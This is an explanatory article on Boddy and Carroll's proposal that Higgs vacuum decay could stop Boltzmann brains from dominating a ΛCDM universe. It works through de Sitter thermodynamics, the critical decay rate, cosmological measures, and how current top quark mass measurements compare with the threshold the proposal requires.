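# Boddy and Carroll's proposal that Higgs vacuum decay solves the Boltzmann brain problem

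## Why an ever-expanding universe seems to produce Boltzmann brains

In August 2013 Kimberly Boddy and Sean Carroll, physicists at the California Institute of Technology, proposed that an instability of the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass, might solve the Boltzmann brain problem. A Boltzmann brain is an observer formed by a random fluctuation, with apparent memories of a past that did not happen. In *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us From the Menace of the Boltzmann Brains?*, Boddy and Carroll (2013) argued that under ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, such observers will vastly outnumber people unless the vacuum, the present state of empty space, decays first. The Higgs field might cause that decay without any new particles or forces. For the decay to come soon enough, though, the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, would need a mass of about 178 gigaelectronvolts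 (GeV). The measured average at the time was 173.2 GeV, and Boddy and Carroll put the gap at 5.6 standard deviations. In a blog post, *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, Carroll (2013) bet that the measured average was about right, and predicted that either the top quark's mass is 178 GeV or some unknown physics makes the vacuum unstable. If the mass is 178 GeV, the universe as we know it has something like ten billion years left.

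### Boltzmann's fluctuating world

The reasoning behind the problem dates from the late nineteenth century, when Ludwig Boltzmann explained the behaviour of heat by counting the ways molecules can be arranged. The molecules of a gas have an enormous number of possible arrangements, most of which look alike from outside. The entropy of a state is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements that share its outward appearance and k is a constant. High-entropy states have many arrangements, so a gas that shuffles at random nearly always moves toward them.

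On the statistical account, the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of a closed system never falls, is only overwhelmingly likely to hold. The probability of a downward fluctuation of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), with entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant k. For a hundred molecules to gather in the left half of their box, ΔS is about 69 and the odds are one in 10³⁰. For the 10²³ molecules in a few litres of air, ΔS is about 7×10²², so nobody will ever see them do this, but in a box that lasts forever it happens again and again.

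In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) traces how this became an argument about the universe. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded mechanical system eventually returns very close to any state it has been in, and Ernst Zermelo objected that entropy therefore cannot increase permanently. Boltzmann gave several replies, not all consistent with each other. One was that the universe, or a large part of it around us, started in a very improbable state, and physicists now generally accept a version of this. Another, which Boltzmann credited to his assistant, Dr Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and dead, and that we live in the aftermath of a rare fluctuation about the size of a galaxy. On this view, we find ourselves in such a region because nothing lives anywhere else.

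Arthur Eddington pointed out the flaw in 1931. If a fluctuation's probability falls off as e^(−ΔS), small fluctuations exponentially outnumber large ones. A fluctuation big enough for one solar system is far more common than one big enough for a galaxy, and we could exist without the rest of the galaxy. So an observer in Boltzmann's world should expect to see as much disorder as is compatible with the observer's existence. Richard Feynman made the same point to first-year students: if the world were a fluctuation, each newly examined part of it should look disordered, but it doesn't. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended the reasoning to conclude that the most likely observer is a bare brain surrounded by equilibrium.

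A Boltzmann brain's memories would not be evidence of past events. An ordinary photograph of a birthday party is evidence of the party because both belong to one chain of events that began at low entropy. If random motions assembled the same photograph, or a memory of the party, there would be no reason to think that the party had happened.

On a planet with a star shining on it, evolution makes brains far more easily than chance does. But in a universe at equilibrium, the star and planet would first have to fluctuate into existence, which requires a far larger drop in entropy than a brain fluctuating into existence on its own.

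### Empty space with a temperature

For most of the twentieth century none of this troubled cosmologists, because the universe, unlike an ancient box of gas, is only 13.8 billion years old and began at very low entropy. It also seemed that the universe would either recollapse long before chance could assemble a brain, or expand and thin out until nothing remained to fluctuate.

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Whatever drives the acceleration is called dark energy, and the simplest candidate is a cosmological constant, written Λ, which is a fixed energy that belongs to empty space itself. Matter thins out as space grows, but the density of this energy stays the same (Janssen 2026, *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*). The model that combines Λ with cold dark matter is called ΛCDM. The far future of a ΛCDM universe is de Sitter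 space, which is empty space expanding exponentially under a constant positive vacuum energy.

De Sitter space has a temperature slightly above absolute zero. Distances in it grow so fast that light from far enough away never arrives, so every observer is surrounded by a horizon. For the measured Λ, the horizon is about 17 billion light years away. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that this horizon, like that of a black hole, comes with thermal radiation. Its temperature is T = H/2π, where H = √(Λ/3) is the final, constant expansion rate, in units where the speed of light, the reduced Planck constant ħ and Boltzmann's constant k all equal 1. In ordinary units, T = ħH/2πk. Janssen gives Λ as 1.1×10⁻⁵² per square metre, which makes H about 1.8×10⁻¹⁸ per second and T about 2×10⁻³⁰ kelvin. By comparison, the radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin.

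The horizon also has an entropy S equal to a quarter of its area in Planck units, the natural units of quantum gravity. This gives S = 3π/GΛ, where G is Newton's constant, or about 10¹²² for the measured Λ. Boddy and Carroll treat the space inside the horizon as a system in thermal equilibrium with that entropy. Such a system is a very large and very cold version of Boltzmann's eternal box, and it follows from the model that cosmologists fitted to the astronomical data.

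### The price of a brain

Anything that fluctuates into existence in such a space has to draw its energy, mc², from the thermal radiation. Radiation at temperature T that gives up energy E loses entropy E/T. In units of k, the entropy therefore falls by ΔS = mc²/kT, and the probability of the fluctuation carries a factor exp(−mc²/kT). For a one-kilogram brain, mc² is 9×10¹⁶ joules and kT is 3×10⁻⁵³ joules, so the factor is about exp(−3×10⁶⁹), a decimal that begins with more than 10⁶⁹ zeros.

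A Boltzmann brain would form slowly. In Carroll's description, rare energetic photons collide and make pairs of particles. Most pairs annihilate at once, but a few drift apart, and very occasionally enough of the surviving particles lie close together to form an object. The process resembles the reverse of a brain freezing and falling apart in empty space.

Published exponents for the fluctuation rate differ widely. Carroll required only Avogadro's number of protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter, and got an exponent of 10⁶⁶. In the 2013 paper, Boddy and Carroll wrote the rate as exp(−10ˣ), with x from 10 to 100 depending on which fluctuations one counts. This uncertainty of ninety orders of magnitude in the exponent hardly matters to the argument.

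Carroll shows why with two toy universes, each as big as the universe we can now observe. Both contain the same ordinary observers, meaning observers who evolved from the low-entropy early universe, as we believe we did. Their number is at least 10¹¹, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, and at most 10¹²⁴, which leaves ample room for simulated minds. The first universe lasts about as long as ours has so far. Its expected number of Boltzmann brains is 10⁹⁶ × exp(−10⁶⁶), which is effectively zero. The second lasts for a time of order exp(10¹²²), long enough for a system with the entropy of de Sitter space to run through all its states, and it contains about exp(10¹²²) brains. Dividing that number by exp(10⁶⁶) barely changes it. Both results would be the same if the exponent 66 were 10 or 100.

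ΛCDM is in a worse position than the second universe because it lasts forever and keeps expanding. Consider a comoving region, one that grows with the expansion and so keeps the same contents. Ordinary observers stop evolving there once its gas and stars are spent, so their number is finite. But the region's volume grows about twentyfold every 17 billion years. For one-kilogram brains, that growth makes up for the factor exp(−3×10⁶⁹) after about 10⁶⁹ such periods, and from then on each period produces more brains than all the earlier ones combined. Because space-time is unlimited, any formation rate above zero produces an unlimited number of brains.

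Counting only observers whose surroundings look like ours does not solve the problem. A fluctuation with the mass of the Earth has an exponent near 10⁹⁴, which makes it far rarer than a lone brain, but eternal de Sitter space still produces an unlimited number of such fluctuations. Boddy and Carroll explicitly include observers in exactly our present condition, with all our memories and impressions. In ΛCDM, nearly all of those observers would be fluctuations too, so Boddy and Carroll call the theory cognitively unstable, meaning that its truth would undermine our evidence for it.

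### Known physics and its premises

Physicists mostly discuss Boltzmann brains in connection with the multiverse, a hypothetical collection of regions with different laws or constants. In Janssen's introduction, a typical case, the brains appear at the end, after string theory and bubble universes, as an example of how hard it is to make predictions in a cosmos where everything happens infinitely often. Boddy and Carroll insisted that the problem arises even in a single universe, provided that it has the measured Λ and obeys general relativity and ordinary quantum field theory.

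Boddy and Carroll called the Boltzmann brain problem a difficulty of known physics, "or at least the simplest interpretation thereof". The qualification matters because nobody has detected radiation from a cosmological horizon, and nobody is likely to, since its temperature would be only 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. It is also open to challenge whether a thermal spectrum means that objects actually form, and Boddy and Carroll later doubted that it does.

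The other premise, that dark energy stays constant, has looked less secure since March 2025. That month, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) found leading cosmologists split over the result. In August 2026, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reported a preference for changing dark energy of 2.7 standard deviations when DESI data are combined with the Big Bang's leftover radiation, and 3.2 when supernovae are added. The new data moved the first result slightly back toward ΛCDM, the model in which dark energy is constant. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) used a larger set of supernovae and found a preference of 2.5 or 3.1 standard deviations, depending on the method, but only a weak preference in a Bayesian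 comparison. Physicists usually require five standard deviations to claim a discovery, so constant dark energy is still a reasonable assumption, though a shakier one than it was in 2013.

Fading dark energy would not necessarily eliminate Boltzmann brains. That depends on the value the energy eventually reaches, and the fits describe the expansion only up to now, so extending them into the far future is guesswork. If the energy falls to zero or below, there is no permanent de Sitter phase, and this form of the problem disappears. Boddy and Carroll mention this possibility as quintessence, a field whose energy changes with time, and Carroll objected in 2013 that it needs very tiny, finely tuned parameters. If the energy instead settles at a positive value, however small, space still ends up with a horizon and a temperature. Brains then form even more rarely, but their number still has no limit.

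## How fast space must decay to prevent Boltzmann brains

Eternal de Sitter space produces Boltzmann brains without limit, so Boddy and Carroll propose that it ends early. In vacuum decay, a field in a small patch of space tunnels through an energy barrier from one low-energy state to an even lower one. A very small patch shrinks away because the wall around it requires more energy than its interior releases. A larger patch keeps growing because the energy released rises with its volume, while the energy needed for the wall rises only with its area. The wall soon moves at nearly the speed of light, so it would arrive with almost no warning. Physicists call a vacuum that can decay like this metastable, however long the decay may take.

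In a space that did not expand, any decay rate above zero would be enough. Let Γ be the number of bubbles that form per unit volume per unit time. In *On the Topological Phases of Eternal Inflation*, Sekino, Shenker and Susskind (2010) note that the bubbles would fill such a space after a time of about Γ^(−1/4). A smaller Γ would only delay this.

In de Sitter space, a bubble can capture only the region that lay within the horizon distance, 1/H, when it formed. From then on, it grows only as space itself stretches. A later bubble also has a reach of 1/H, but space has expanded by then, so it captures a smaller share of the whole. If bubbles are rare, expansion creates old vacuum faster than they consume it. Carroll points out that Alan Guth's original model of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe, had the same flaw. The bubbles that should have ended the burst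 could not end it everywhere.

### The critical decay rate

A point in space is still in the old vacuum at time t only if no bubble has formed in its past light cone, the region of space and time from which something moving at up to light speed could have reached it. Bubbles form at random, so the chance that none has formed in a space-time volume V₄ is exp(−ΓV₄).

In de Sitter space the past light cone stops widening as one follows it back. Beyond the last few Hubble times (a Hubble time is 1/H, here about 17 billion years), its cross-section is a sphere of radius 1/H and volume 4π/3H³. Each further unit of time adds that much to V₄, so V₄ is about (4π/3H³)t. The survival probability is therefore exp(−κHt), where

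κ = (4π/3)Γ/H⁴

is the expected number of bubbles in one horizon volume during one Hubble time. Meanwhile, the total volume of space grows as exp(3Ht). Multiplying the two gives the volume still in the old vacuum:

V = V₀ exp[(3 − κ)Ht].

This shrinks only if κ is greater than 3, which means that Γ must exceed 9H⁴/4π. That value is the critical decay rate.

If κ = 1, then after ten Hubble times any given point has only one chance in 22,000 of having survived, yet the old vacuum occupies e²⁰, or about 485 million, times its original volume. If κ = 4, the old vacuum has shrunk over the same time to e⁻¹⁰, or one part in 22,000, of its original volume. So when decay is slow, each inhabitant can be almost certain to be destroyed while the total volume in which Boltzmann brains can form keeps growing. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026), which examines a proposed limit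 on how long inflation can last, uses the same κ and gets different answers depending on whether the limit applies to one observer's surroundings or to the total volume.

The expected number of brains is their formation rate times the total space-time volume that remains in the old vacuum. If κ is above 3, that volume is finite, about V₀/[H(κ − 3)], and a factor like exp(−3×10⁶⁹) in the formation rate makes the expected number practically zero. If κ is 3 or less, the volume is infinite, and so is the expected number of brains, however rarely they form. The threshold decay rate therefore depends on H, not on the rate at which brains form.

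### Page's twenty billion years

The physicist Don Page applied this reasoning to our own universe seven years before Boddy and Carroll. He had earlier assumed that the universe would end everywhere at once after a fixed time, which gave a limit of about 10⁶⁰ years. In *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, Page (2006) recognised that random decay must be far quicker, because it always misses some regions, which keep growing.

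The astronomical data of the time gave 1/H as 16 ± 2 billion years and the critical rate as about (18 billion years)⁻⁴, or one bubble every 18 billion years in a cube 18 billion light years on a side. (The value of Λ used above gives 19 instead of 18.) If the vacuum decays at least this fast, its half-life from today is under about 16 billion years for the central values, and less than 19 billion years even for the slowest expansion Page considered.

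A universe decaying at the critical rate would have had about a 95% chance of surviving until now. The risk has been low so far because our past light cone is still small. Page put the present chance of destruction at one in 96 billion per year, rising eventually to about one in 6 billion. For a population of nearly 7 billion, the present rate means an expected seven deaths per century, in the form of a one-in-a-billion chance that everybody dies.

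Page did not regard the conclusion as secure. It rests on comparing ordinary observers with brains inside one comoving region, which is an assumption if space is infinite. The decay rate would also have to be oddly tuned. Our existence can explain why the vacuum doesn't decay much faster, since we probably wouldn't be here if it did, but not why it doesn't decay more slowly, since ordinary observers would evolve just as well in a universe that later filled with brains.

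### A threshold in the Higgs and top masses

Page's argument did not depend on what makes the vacuum decay. In *(No) Eternal Inflation and Precision Higgs Physics* (2008), Arkani-Hamed, Dubovsky and colleagues connected the critical rate to quantities that a particle accelerator can measure. If no undiscovered particles affect the Higgs field, its energy at very large field values is largely fixed by the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark and the strength of the strong nuclear force. These quantities therefore determine whether the field has a far vacuum (a lower-energy state at such a value) and how quickly space tunnels toward it.

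Nobody had yet found the Higgs boson. For a Higgs mass of 115 GeV, just above the experimental lower limit of the time, the decay rate reached the critical value at a top mass of 174.4 GeV, and each additional GeV of Higgs mass raised that top mass by 0.3 GeV. At the Higgs mass Boddy and Carroll used, 125.7 GeV, the formula gives nearly 178 GeV, the figure their proposal depends on.

The decay also cannot be much faster than the critical rate, or we would probably not have survived this long. Our past light cone has a space-time volume of about 0.08/H⁴, so at the critical rate the expected number of bubbles in it is 0.057, which implies a 94% chance of survival. If we require that chance to be at least 5%, the expected number of bubbles can be at most 3, so Γ can be at most 52 times the critical rate.

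A factor of 52 in the decay rate Γ corresponds to a tiny range of masses. The rate depends exponentially on the properties of the Higgs field, so a shift of only about 0.05 × ln f GeV in the Higgs mass multiplies Γ by a factor f. For f = 52, the shift is 0.2 GeV in the Higgs mass, or equivalently 0.06 GeV in the top mass. Page had been willing to consider rates up to a thousand times the minimum, which would widen the window only to about 0.35 GeV in the Higgs mass. Both windows are much smaller than the theoretical error that Arkani-Hamed and colleagues estimated for their own calculation, which was roughly 3 GeV in the Higgs mass, or 1 GeV in the top mass.

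Masses within such a narrow range would be a striking coincidence, and the paper discusses whether some principle of quantum gravity might forbid a universe that inflates forever. Physicists have trouble defining any exactly measurable quantity in such a universe, and the Boltzmann brains in Page's argument were another reason to doubt that one is possible. The authors did not find the idea of such a principle especially plausible. The paper notes that "oNe of the AutHors doesn't believe" the arguments, with capitals that match Nima Arkani-Hamed's initials.

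Masses in the window would imply that the expansion must end, but masses outside it would not rule that out, because unknown particles could make space decay faster.

Boddy and Carroll call the critical rate the threshold for percolation, but percolation usually requires only that bubbles join into a connected network that stretches across space. In a space that isn't expanding, this happens once bubbles fill about 29% of it, according to the review *Cosmological phase transitions* (2023). In de Sitter space, Guth and Erick Weinberg showed in 1983 that percolation begins somewhere between Γ = 1.1×10⁻⁶ H⁴ and 0.24 H⁴, while the critical rate is 0.72 H⁴. Between the two thresholds, the bubbles form a connected network, but the old vacuum keeps growing. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues acknowledge the difference and admit to being "somewhat sloppy in the terminology".

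Sekino and colleagues use a model by Benoît Mandelbrot to show how the undecayed share of space can shrink to zero while its total volume keeps growing. Start with a lattice of white cubes, which represent undecayed space, and paint each one black with probability P to represent decay. Divide every cube that is still white into eight smaller ones, paint each of those black with the same probability, and repeat. Each round represents a doubling of the universe in every direction. After n rounds the white share of the lattice is (1 − P)ⁿ, which tends to zero for any P above zero. But the number of white cubes changes by a factor of 8(1 − P) per round, so it grows without limit unless P is at least 7/8. Well below that value, the black regions can already form an endless network of tubes, with an endless white network running through it. Because the number of Boltzmann brains depends on the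 number of white cubes, preventing them requires P to reach 7/8, not just the lower value at which the black regions connect.

### How to count in an infinite universe

All of this assumes that one should count observers inside a comoving region. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many brains, in which case their ratio depends on the order in which one counts them. For example, half the whole numbers are even if one lists them in the usual order, but two thirds are even if one lists two even numbers after each odd one, though both lists contain the same numbers. A cosmological measure is a rule that sets the order for counting cosmic events.

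Cosmologists developed measures mainly for eternal inflation, the hypothesis that early inflation continues in some regions and still produces new "pocket" universes. Boddy and Carroll adapted three of them to a universe with no early inflation. In the proper-time and scale-factor measures, one starts with a finite region of the early universe, follows it forward along the paths of freely falling particles, counts everything up to a cutoff, and then moves the cutoff toward infinity. The cutoff is the same on every path, and is set by the reading on a clock carried along the path in the proper-time measure and by the amount of expansion in the scale-factor measure.

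The causal patch measure counts only events that could have sent a signal to the end of a single path through spacetime. Once the universe is nearly empty, these are the events inside one horizon.

The required decay rate also depends on the energy of the far vacuum. In the table, Γ is the decay rate and Γ_BB is the rate at which brains form, both per unit of space-time volume. The entries give the condition that must hold under each measure for ordinary observers to outnumber brains.

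| Measure | Far vacuum with positive energy | Far vacuum with zero energy | Far vacuum with negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper time | No decay rate is enough | Γ > 9H⁴/4π | Γ > 9H⁴/4π |
| Scale factor | No decay rate is enough | Γ > 9H⁴/4π | Γ > 9H⁴/4π |
| Causal patch | No decay rate is enough | Γ > 9H⁴/4π | Γ > Γ_BB |

If the vacuum that space decays into has positive energy, it is itself a de Sitter space with a temperature. Space would then fluctuate between the two vacua forever, and Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers under any of the measures. If the new vacuum has zero or negative energy, space cannot return to the old one. The proper-time and scale-factor measures then both count the whole surviving volume, so the condition κ > 3 applies again.

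The causal patch measure gives a different answer because it excludes the growth of space. The patch has a fixed volume of 4π/(3H³), and a bubble reaches the path after an average time of 1/(κH). Multiplying these by Γ_BB gives the expected number of brains in the patch, Γ_BB/Γ. The vacuum can therefore take an extremely long time to decay, provided that it usually does so before the first brain forms.

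This works only if the bubble ends the path. Inside a bubble with negative vacuum energy, space collapses to a singularity soon after the wall passes, so the count of brains stops. In a bubble with zero vacuum energy, the path continues forever through flat space, which has no horizon. Light from more and more of the old vacuum reaches it, so the patch eventually includes an infinite volume and an infinite number of brains.

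### Whether the causal patch is the right measure

The choice between these measures changes the required decay rate by a factor of roughly exp(10⁶⁹). Carroll wrote in the blog post that he was not sure there was any principled reason to believe in the causal patch measure, other than that "it gives an acceptable answer".

Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel's *A paradox in the global description of the multiverse* had replied to Page with an argument based on black holes. When a black hole evaporates, the quantum state of the star that formed it seems to exist twice, once inside the hole and once in the radiation outside. Quantum mechanics forbids such copying, but nobody can see both copies, so the contradiction disappears if physics has to describe only what a single observer could see. Bousso and Freivogel proposed the same restriction for the whole universe, which would exclude the enormous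 volumes beyond the horizon and the Boltzmann brains in them. The argument is serious, but it extends a lesson about black holes to cosmology by analogy.

The causal patch has a weakness in an inflating multiverse, where its predictions depend on the initial state. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) notes that it has a severe Boltzmann brain problem if the initial state is the one James Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed. Boddy and Carroll's version avoids this problem because it starts from a single known vacuum.

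Their assumption that there was no early inflation also determines the result in the scale-factor row of the table. In *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) applied that measure to eternal inflation and found that slow decay can be acceptable. New pocket universes keep forming, each with its own ordinary observers, so the numbers of ordinary observers and brains grow at the same rate and the ratio of brains to ordinary observers settles at a finite value. That ratio is small if every vacuum that can host brains decays faster than it makes them, and if the vacuum that fills most of the volume meets a stricter condition.

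The cosmologist Andrei Linde proposed a similar solution. *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* (Page 2006) illustrates it with imaginary people who are lucid for a hundred years and then senile for trillions. Each person is senile for most of their life, but if the population grows fast enough, most people alive at any moment are lucid. Page found this solution possible but not very natural, because the outcome still depends on how one orders two infinite sets. Boddy and Carroll's universe has only one generation, so Linde's solution does not apply to it.

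One could also use observation to choose the measure. In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) argue for treating measures like any other theory and discarding those that make false predictions. They reject the proper-time measure because, in eternal inflation, it implies that typical observers are fluctuations in the very early universe. By this standard, the causal patch's acceptable answer counts in its favour. But then the evidence that we are not Boltzmann brains may bear only on which measure to use, and not on the top quark. Page conceded as much about the comoving-volume rule in the second of the 2006 papers, acknowledging that it fits our observations worse than its rivals do unless the universe really is decaying that fast.

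## Whether the Higgs field decays fast enough, and whether it has to

Whether the Higgs field decays at the critical rate depends mainly on how strongly it interacts with itself.

In empty space the Higgs field has the same value everywhere, about 246 GeV. At much larger values φ, its energy density is close to V = ¼λφ⁴, where λ is the field's self-coupling. The measured Higgs mass implies that λ is about 0.13 at collider energies. If λ stayed at 0.13 for larger values of the field, the energy density would keep rising with φ and our vacuum would be stable.

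But couplings change with the energy at which particles interact, and at field value φ the relevant energy is roughly φ. The top quark changes λ the most, because it couples to the Higgs field far more strongly than any other matter particle. It lowers λ by 6y⁴/16π² for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of energy, where y is its coupling to the field, just below 1 at collider energies. Other particles partly offset this, but λ still reaches zero near 10¹⁰ GeV and is slightly negative beyond that.

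The strong force weakens y as the energy rises, so λ eventually stops falling and starts to rise. The potential therefore has a second, deeper minimum, the far vacuum. Masina and Quiros (2024), in *On electroweak metastability and Higgs inflation*, place it near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, for top masses close to the edge of stability.

If the top quark were slightly lighter than measured, λ would stay positive throughout. Buttazzo, Degrassi and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the near-criticality of the Higgs boson*, extrapolated the couplings with the best precision of the time and found our vacuum metastable but close to being stable. They considered this the most important lesson of the Higgs data up to then.

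### The decay rate

Decay starts when a bubble of some radius R tunnels into existence. Boddy and Carroll give the number of bubbles per unit volume and time, apart from a smaller correction in the exponent, as

Γ ≈ R⁻⁴ exp(−8π²/3|λ|),

with λ taken at the energy 1/R. If λ were the same negative number at every energy, bubbles of all sizes would have the same exponent. Since it varies, the rate is dominated by bubbles for which |λ| is near its largest, with 1/R around 10¹⁷ GeV. That is a radius of about 2×10⁻³³ metres.

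H is 1.2×10⁻⁴² GeV, so the critical rate is about 10⁻²³⁶ R⁻⁴. To reach that rate, the exponential must be at least 10⁻²³⁶, so 8π²/(3|λ|) can be at most 543 and |λ| must be at least 0.048.

The actual value of |λ| is much smaller. From current measurements, Zhang (2026), in *Gauge Field Fluctuations Protect the Higgs Vacuum When a Small Universe Begins*, puts λ at −0.0098 at an energy of 3.4×10¹⁵ GeV, and finds that each extra GeV of top quark mass lowers it by 0.0066. With |λ| = 0.01, the exponential is 10⁻¹¹⁴³, which is too small by about 900 powers of ten. At 173.34 GeV, the top mass that Buttazzo and colleagues used, |λ| would be about 0.015 and the exponential would be too small by about 530 powers of ten. If λ keeps falling at the same rate, |λ| reaches 0.048 at a top mass of roughly 178.5 GeV, close to the 178 GeV that Boddy and Carroll's proposal needs.

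Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) made the first complete calculation of the vacuum's lifetime in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*. Adding up bubbles of every size had given an infinite decay rate, so physicists had assumed that the most likely size dominates. Andreassen and colleagues called that assumption "a bit cavalier" and showed that higher-order quantum corrections make the sum finite. They estimate the lifetime at 10¹⁶¹ years, with 95% confidence that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years.

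These lifetimes are values of Γ^(−1/4), which is 19 billion years at the critical rate. Because Γ varies as the inverse fourth power of the lifetime, the central estimate makes decay about 10⁶⁰³ times too slow to stop Boltzmann brains. With a lifetime of 10⁶⁵ years, decay would still be 10²¹⁹ times too slow.

Under the causal patch measure, however, the vacuum only has to decay faster than brains form. The factor of 10⁻¹¹⁴³ in the decay rate is far larger than the factor of exp(−3×10⁶⁹) for brain formation, and the two would be equal only if |λ| were about 10⁻⁶⁸. In practice, any instability is enough, provided that the far vacuum has negative energy. Boddy and Carroll think it very likely does, because only a negligible range of masses would put its energy between zero and that of our vacuum.

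### The top quark's mass in 2013 and now

Boddy and Carroll compared the measured mass of the top quark with two thresholds. Above 171.4 ± 0.2 GeV the vacuum is metastable, and above 178.2 ± 1.2 GeV it decays faster than the critical rate. The measured average from the Tevatron, 173.20 ± 0.87 GeV, falls between them. Boddy and Carroll put it 5.6 standard deviations below the upper threshold, but that figure leaves out the threshold's 1.2 GeV theoretical error. Including that error and the uncertainty in the strong force reduces the gap to 3.3 standard deviations.

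They also had some reason to doubt the measured mass. Experiments usually find it by comparing collision debris with simulations, but the mass parameter in a simulation is not exactly the top quark's pole mass, which the stability calculation uses. The CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider had instead derived the pole mass from the rate at which top quarks are produced, and got 176.7 GeV, with an error of +3.8 or −3.4 GeV. A mass of 178 GeV was well within that range.

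Later measurements put the top quark's mass below the range the proposal needs. For the current Higgs mass of 125.13 GeV and strong coupling of 0.1180 ± 0.0009, Boddy and Carroll's formula gives a critical top mass of 177.9 GeV. Baer and Barger (2026) review recent values of the top quark's pole mass in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*. The average from production rates is 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV. One CMS analysis found 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV, though it neglected effects that might raise the result by about 1 GeV. A global fit by Ball, ter Hoeve and Stegeman, which includes short-lived pairings of a top quark with its antiparticle, found 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV. The direct measurement that Zhang uses is 172.60 ± 0.27 GeV.

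The last column of the table adds the theoretical error and the uncertainty in the strong coupling to the measurement error.

| Top mass (GeV) | Distance below the critical line (GeV) | Standard deviations, measurement error only | Standard deviations, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Tevatron average: 173.20 ± 0.87 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 2013, CMS production rate: 176.7 (+3.8/−3.4) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
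| Now, direct: 172.60 ± 0.27 | 5.3 | 20 | 4.1 |
| Now, average from production rates: 172.1 ± 0.6 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| Now, CMS: 170.5 ± 0.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Now, global fit: 172.81 ± 0.26 | 5.1 | 19 | 4.0 |

The last column probably understates the present gap, because the 1.2 GeV error comes from the 2008 calculation by Arkani-Hamed and colleagues and is now much larger than the other errors. Andreassen and colleagues' more complete calculation puts the boundary between slow and rapid decay at 177.7 GeV, according to Zhang, so the boundary has hardly changed.

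Doubts about the mass definition remain, but in the calibrations that Baer and Barger cite, the simulation mass and the pole mass differ by only 0.35 to 0.9 GeV. The only estimate that still gives some support to a top mass near 178 GeV is inferred from other precision measurements. It is 175.2 ± 1.8 GeV, about 1.5 standard deviations below the critical line.

Carroll won the bet on the measured average. The only part of his 2013 prediction that is still plausible is that unknown physics destabilises the vacuum.

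### Full stability, and the effect of new particles

The Higgs vacuum may be stable. If so, it will never decay, and Boddy and Carroll's proposal does not solve the Boltzmann brain problem, even with the causal patch measure.

Steudtner (2024), in *Stability of the Higgs Potential in the Standard Model and Beyond*, finds that the vacuum would be stable if the top mass were below 171.1 GeV. That is 5.1 standard deviations below the mass from simulations, but only 1.9 below the more cautious pole-mass estimate of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. The vacuum would also be stable if the strong force were stronger, because the top quark's coupling would weaken faster, but the force's strength would have to be 3.7 standard deviations above its measured value. Baer and Barger cite another calculation that puts the boundary at a top mass of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, within about one standard deviation of the average pole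 mass.

Andreassen and colleagues estimated that to rule out stability at three standard deviations, physicists would need to know the top quark's pole mass to better than 0.25 GeV or the strong coupling to better than 0.00025. A future electron–positron collider could measure the mass to a few hundredths of a GeV by scanning collision energies around the point where top quarks start to appear in pairs.

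All these figures assume that no undiscovered particle affects the Higgs field below the Planck energy. The simplest addition is one new scalar field (the same type as the Higgs field) that is unaffected by the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. If it couples to the Higgs field with strength a₂, it adds a₂²/32π² to the change in λ per unit of the logarithm of energy. This term is positive whatever the sign of a₂, so it counteracts the top quark's effect on λ. Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, found that a₂ = 0.2 brings the boundary between a stable and an unstable vacuum close to the current measurements, and that a₂ = 0.6 makes the vacuum stable even if those measurements are off by five standard deviations.

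Other particles could instead make λ more negative, much as the top quark does. Boddy and Carroll mention a fourth, heavier generation of quarks and the heavy right-handed neutrinos proposed in some theories to explain why ordinary neutrinos are so light. Steudtner adds that such matter particles destabilise the Higgs field when they couple to it weakly, but stronger couplings can slow the change in λ so much that it never becomes negative.

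New physics could therefore rescue the proposal, but only if it made |λ| about five times larger and within 1% of the right value. If λ were slightly more negative than that, vacuum decay would probably have destroyed us already. I know of no independent reason to expect new physics to meet these conditions.

### Whether empty space fluctuates at all

In 2014 Boddy and Carroll, now with Jason Pollack, argued that the vacuum may not need to decay. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, questioned the step from "de Sitter space has a temperature" to "objects form in it". They distinguished three things that physicists call fluctuations:

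- Vacuum fluctuations are a spread in the results that a measurement could give. They have real effects, such as a small force between metal plates, but nothing in the vacuum changes over time.
- Measurement-induced fluctuations appear when a device measures a quantum system repeatedly and records varying results. The device has to start in a low-entropy "ready" state, and each record produces entropy.
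- Boltzmann fluctuations happen when the microscopic state keeps changing while the system looks the same from outside, as in Boltzmann's box of gas.

A Boltzmann brain has to form and then think, so it needs a kind of fluctuation that involves change over time. But a quantum state of definite energy E changes only by an overall factor e^(−iEt), which has no observable effect, and a thermal mixture of such states does not change either. A particle detector placed in de Sitter space would register thermal radiation, but the vacuum contains no detectors, and one left there would settle into equilibrium.

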